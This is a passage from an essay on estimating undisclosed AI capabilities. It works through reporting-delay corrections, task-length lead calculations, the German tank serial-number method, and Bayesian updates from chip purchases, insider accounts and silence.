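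If the score is new, the best model gained 12 points in six months instead of 6 points. That raises the estimated pace, but one jump is weak evidence that the faster pace will last. A forecaster who found the last three rows equally plausible would predict 85 on average, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

When the British government revealed in 1997 that GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography in 1970, people had good reason to raise their estimate of what GCHQ knew in the 1970s, but not of how fast cryptography was advancing in 1997. The AI companies have withheld the dates of their cryptographic discoveries, so forecasters can't yet choose confidently between the rows.

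Evidence can also change a forecaster's estimate of how fast AI is improving without changing their estimate of how capable it is now. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes such evidence, though METR is uncertain what caused the acceleration. A forecaster who accepts the finding should expect faster progress at Anthropic, but doesn't need to believe that the company has an undisclosed model.

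### Correcting for late reports

Recent incidents are undercounted because some haven't surfaced yet. Suppose 40% of incidents normally surface within six months, and outsiders know of four from a period that ended six months ago. Then about ten probably occurred, since 4 / 0.4 = 10.

Insurers developed a version of this correction in the 1980s to allow for claims that customers had yet to make. According to *Nowcast-It*, researchers then applied it to HIV, and later to Ebola and COVID-19. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* sets out the relationship the correction relies on: the number of events that surface after a given delay is the total number of events multiplied by the probability of that delay.

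To estimate those probabilities, epidemiologists arrange past cases by when they happened and how long they took to surface. Here is an invented example for secret uses of AI weapons, assuming that all of them surface within 18 months.

| When the incidents happened | Known after 6 months | Known after 12 months | Known after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of year 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Second half of year 1 | 8 | 14 | Too early |
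| First half of year 2 | 4 | Too early | Too early |

Between 6 and 12 months, the known incidents in the first two rows grew from 12 to 21, a factor of 1.75. Between 12 and 18 months, those in the first row grew from 7 to 10, a factor of 1.43. The product of the two factors is 2.5, so the count after six months is 40% of the final count.

The corrected figures are 10, 20 and 10 incidents. The latest figures in each row, before correction, are 10, 14 and 4, and someone who read only those might conclude that the weapons were falling out of use. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* warns that uncorrected recent counts are always biased downwards in this way.

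Even if the 40% is exactly right, luck affects how many incidents have surfaced. With four known, the true total could easily be anywhere from 6 to 20.

The bigger problem is that the 40% may change. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV in Europe, explains that statisticians can't estimate delays that vary arbitrarily over time, so they have to assume that the pattern is stable or changes in some limited way. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in the delay could severely bias the results, and that delays depended on the day of the week.

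Those delays came from laboratories and health offices that were trying to report, whereas the holder of a secret is trying to keep it and can get better at doing so. If stealthier software cut the share of incidents surfacing within six months from 40% to 20%, four known incidents would imply a total of twenty rather than ten, but the recent counts wouldn't show the change. A single leak can also bring years of old incidents to light in one day. The autonomous drone attacks in Libya and Ukraine took from seven weeks to two years or more to surface, and these cases are too few and their delays too varied for a reliable table. The table also omits incidents that never surface, so the corrected total covers only secrets that eventually get out.

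The correction works best where the law limits the reporting delay, as in Japan, where companies must report a data breach within a few days of discovering it. For covert operations, it is mainly a reminder that a recent lull may reflect late disclosure rather than less activity.

### Turning a lag into a lead

A release lag in months implies a lead in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If that length doubles every four months and the release lag is six months, private models are one and a half doublings ahead, so they can complete tasks about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as long as those public models can complete.

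| Release lag | Lead if task length doubles every 4 months | Lead if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The seven-month column uses METR's older estimate. The recent evidence on private models suggests a lag closer to those in the top two rows than to the one in the bottom row.

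The ratio is less uncertain than the task lengths behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would move the ratio from 2.8 to somewhere between 2.6 and 3.2. A systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect public and private models alike, so most of it would cancel out of the ratio.

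Measuring the lead directly would be much harder. METR (2026) gave an upper bound for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 that was 2.3 times its best estimate, and it had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. So a private model could be 2.8 times ahead of a public one, and the difference would be barely distinguishable from the uncertainty about either model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

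A lead on this measure may also mean less in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times those Google saw. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If task length in real work doubled only once a year, a six-month lag would give a 1.4-fold lead instead of a 2.8-fold one.

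### Counting what the enemy built

Captured equipment can support a firmer estimate than anything the enemy says. In the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures four, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The factory must have built at least 60 tanks, and probably more.

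*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains how to guess how many more. Below the highest number, 60, there are 56 tanks that the army hasn't captured. They lie in four gaps, one before each captured tank, so the average gap is 14. If the gap above 60 is about average too, the total is 60 + 14 = 74. With m as the highest number and k as the number of tanks captured, the average gap is (m − k)/k, which gives:

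N ≈ m + m/k − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) reach the same result more formally in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*. They prove that the highest serial number among k tanks picked at random from N is, on average, k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to m and solving for N gives the formula. When the first serial number is unknown, their estimate is s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the spread between the lowest and highest captured numbers. For the same four tanks, s is 41 and the estimate is about 67.

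Four captured tanks still leave a lot of doubt about the total. If there were 127 tanks, four captured at random would all be numbered 60 or lower about 5% of the time, so a cautious analyst would say there were between 60 and 127.

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared German records of monthly tank production with the serial-number estimates and with what British and American intelligence had believed in 1942.

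| Month | Tanks actually built | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blamed German propaganda, which had led the Allies to overestimate German strength after the quick victories in Poland and France. The analysts used the wheels of two Panther tanks to estimate that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

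The failures are at least as useful to someone looking for hidden capabilities. The analysts estimated that Germany had built at least 670 V-2 rockets by mid-September 1944, when it had built 1,900. Many of the early rockets had serial numbers from a separate series, and Germany had used them up in tests rather than firing them at England or Belgium. So the method worked well for weapons in use but missed experimental ones. The analysts also counted components of the V-1 flying bomb and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 of the bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably built no more than 6,000, because it was short of sheet metal to assemble them. In two years, the analysts underestimated assault gun production by more than 60%, partly because the people collecting serial numbers preferred to look at tanks.

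Analysts still use serial numbers to estimate weapons production in the Ukraine war. A fragment of a Russian-built Geran-2 attack drone numbered 2 appeared in July 2023, and one numbered 421 appeared in October. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia’s Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) concluded that Russia had made at least 420 in that time, or about 3.5 a day. If the October fragment were a random pick from all the drones built by then, the tank formula would give a total of 841. But an army that fires drones soon after building them will mostly leave wreckage with recent numbers, so the true total could have been closer to 421.

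By mid-2025, the serial numbers had reached 30,000. UNITED24 Media estimated that Russia had built about 18,000 of these drones in the first seven months of that year, or about 2,600 a month. That count covers only one series. A second factory marks its drones with different letters, and both factories have since added more series, as CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes.

CSIS's account also shows that a forecaster can learn from a single find that Russia is able to fit a device to a drone, but not how many drones will carry it. In November 2023 a Geran drone was found with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail, and by June 2025 nearly all Gerans carried one. In September 2024 another was found with a Starlink satellite terminal, which never became standard.

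The tank formula works only when each tank is about equally likely to be captured, so it doesn't apply to companies' announcements, because a company chooses what to announce. Its highest published result may be its best, or it may be holding back one that is better by any amount. Capabilities also have no serial numbers, and nobody can infer from the "2" in Anthropic's Model 2 how many unreleased models the company has.

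### Evidence that is hard to hide

After 1940 the Germans replaced tank makers' names with codes to make their markings less informative, but inspectors kept using the same personal stamps, so the Allies could still identify the factories. One Krupp plant filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code on them. Factories needed the serial numbers to trace faults and supply spare parts, and dropping them would have made both harder. The best evidence about secret AI is likely to be evidence that the holder can't remove without giving up something it needs.

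Chip purchases are probably the best physical evidence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a data centre can be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

A company's chip supply is better evidence against a secret capability than for one. A company with a strong secret model might be 80% likely to place a huge chip order, but one without might be 60% likely, because it needs chips to serve customers. The order then raises a 30% forecast only to 36%. A company with such a model might be only a tenth as likely as one without to have too few chips to train a frontier model, so finding that it has too few lowers the forecast from 30% to 4%. The exception is a capability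 that needs little computing, such as guiding a drone with a small computer that anyone can buy.

**Power use** shows that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to work out what a data centre is being used for from measurements such as electricity consumption if a state was trying to hide it. Weapons production figures are similarly limited. Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 of its newest jet drones a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*, but that figure doesn't measure how well the drones find their targets.

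**Insiders' accounts** can reveal things that physical evidence can't. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim, including those about the models themselves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a named insider would publicly describe a capability if it existed, and a 3% chance if it didn't. If we initially thought the capability had a 30% chance of existing, one such account would raise that to 81%, while the lack of one would lower it only to 24%. But ten articles that repeat one insider's story are still one piece of evidence, and the insider may be exaggerating or have misunderstood a test.

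### If the key probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the chance that a company would have shown a capability by now, so the result of the arithmetic is also a guess, and quoting it as 4.1% instead of "about 4%" would make it look more precise than it is. But someone who ignores a silence, or takes it as proof, is also guessing at this chance, without stating the guess so that other people can see it and argue with it.

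A forecaster can base the guess partly on past cases. Of the seven AI models whose dates are reasonably well documented, the public learned of four within about a month of the earliest recorded date, and of the other three after seven, ten and about fifteen months. This suggests a fairly high chance that the public will learn of a major model within a year, but it overstates that chance because the list can't include models the public never learned of.

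The forecaster should then use a range for each input and see which one matters most. Each cell in this table gives the probability that a capability exists after a period of silence.

| Starting probability | 0.2 chance of having seen it by now | 0.5 chance | 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 6% |

Doubling the starting probability roughly doubles the answer, or a little more. Moving from the left column to the right divides the answer by about six. Two forecasters who disagree should therefore spend most of their time on whether the holder would have shown the capability, and less on the starting probability.

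Often they don't need an exact answer even to that question. Suppose a bank would replace its encryption early if it thought there was at least a 10% chance that a rival state could break it, and its forecaster started at 30%. Silence brings the estimate below 10% only if the chance that a real capability would have been seen by now is above about 74%. That threshold is about 56% for a starting estimate of 20%, and about 83% for 40%. A state would probably hide such a capability for years, so the chance is surely well below all three figures, and the bank should replace its encryption early.
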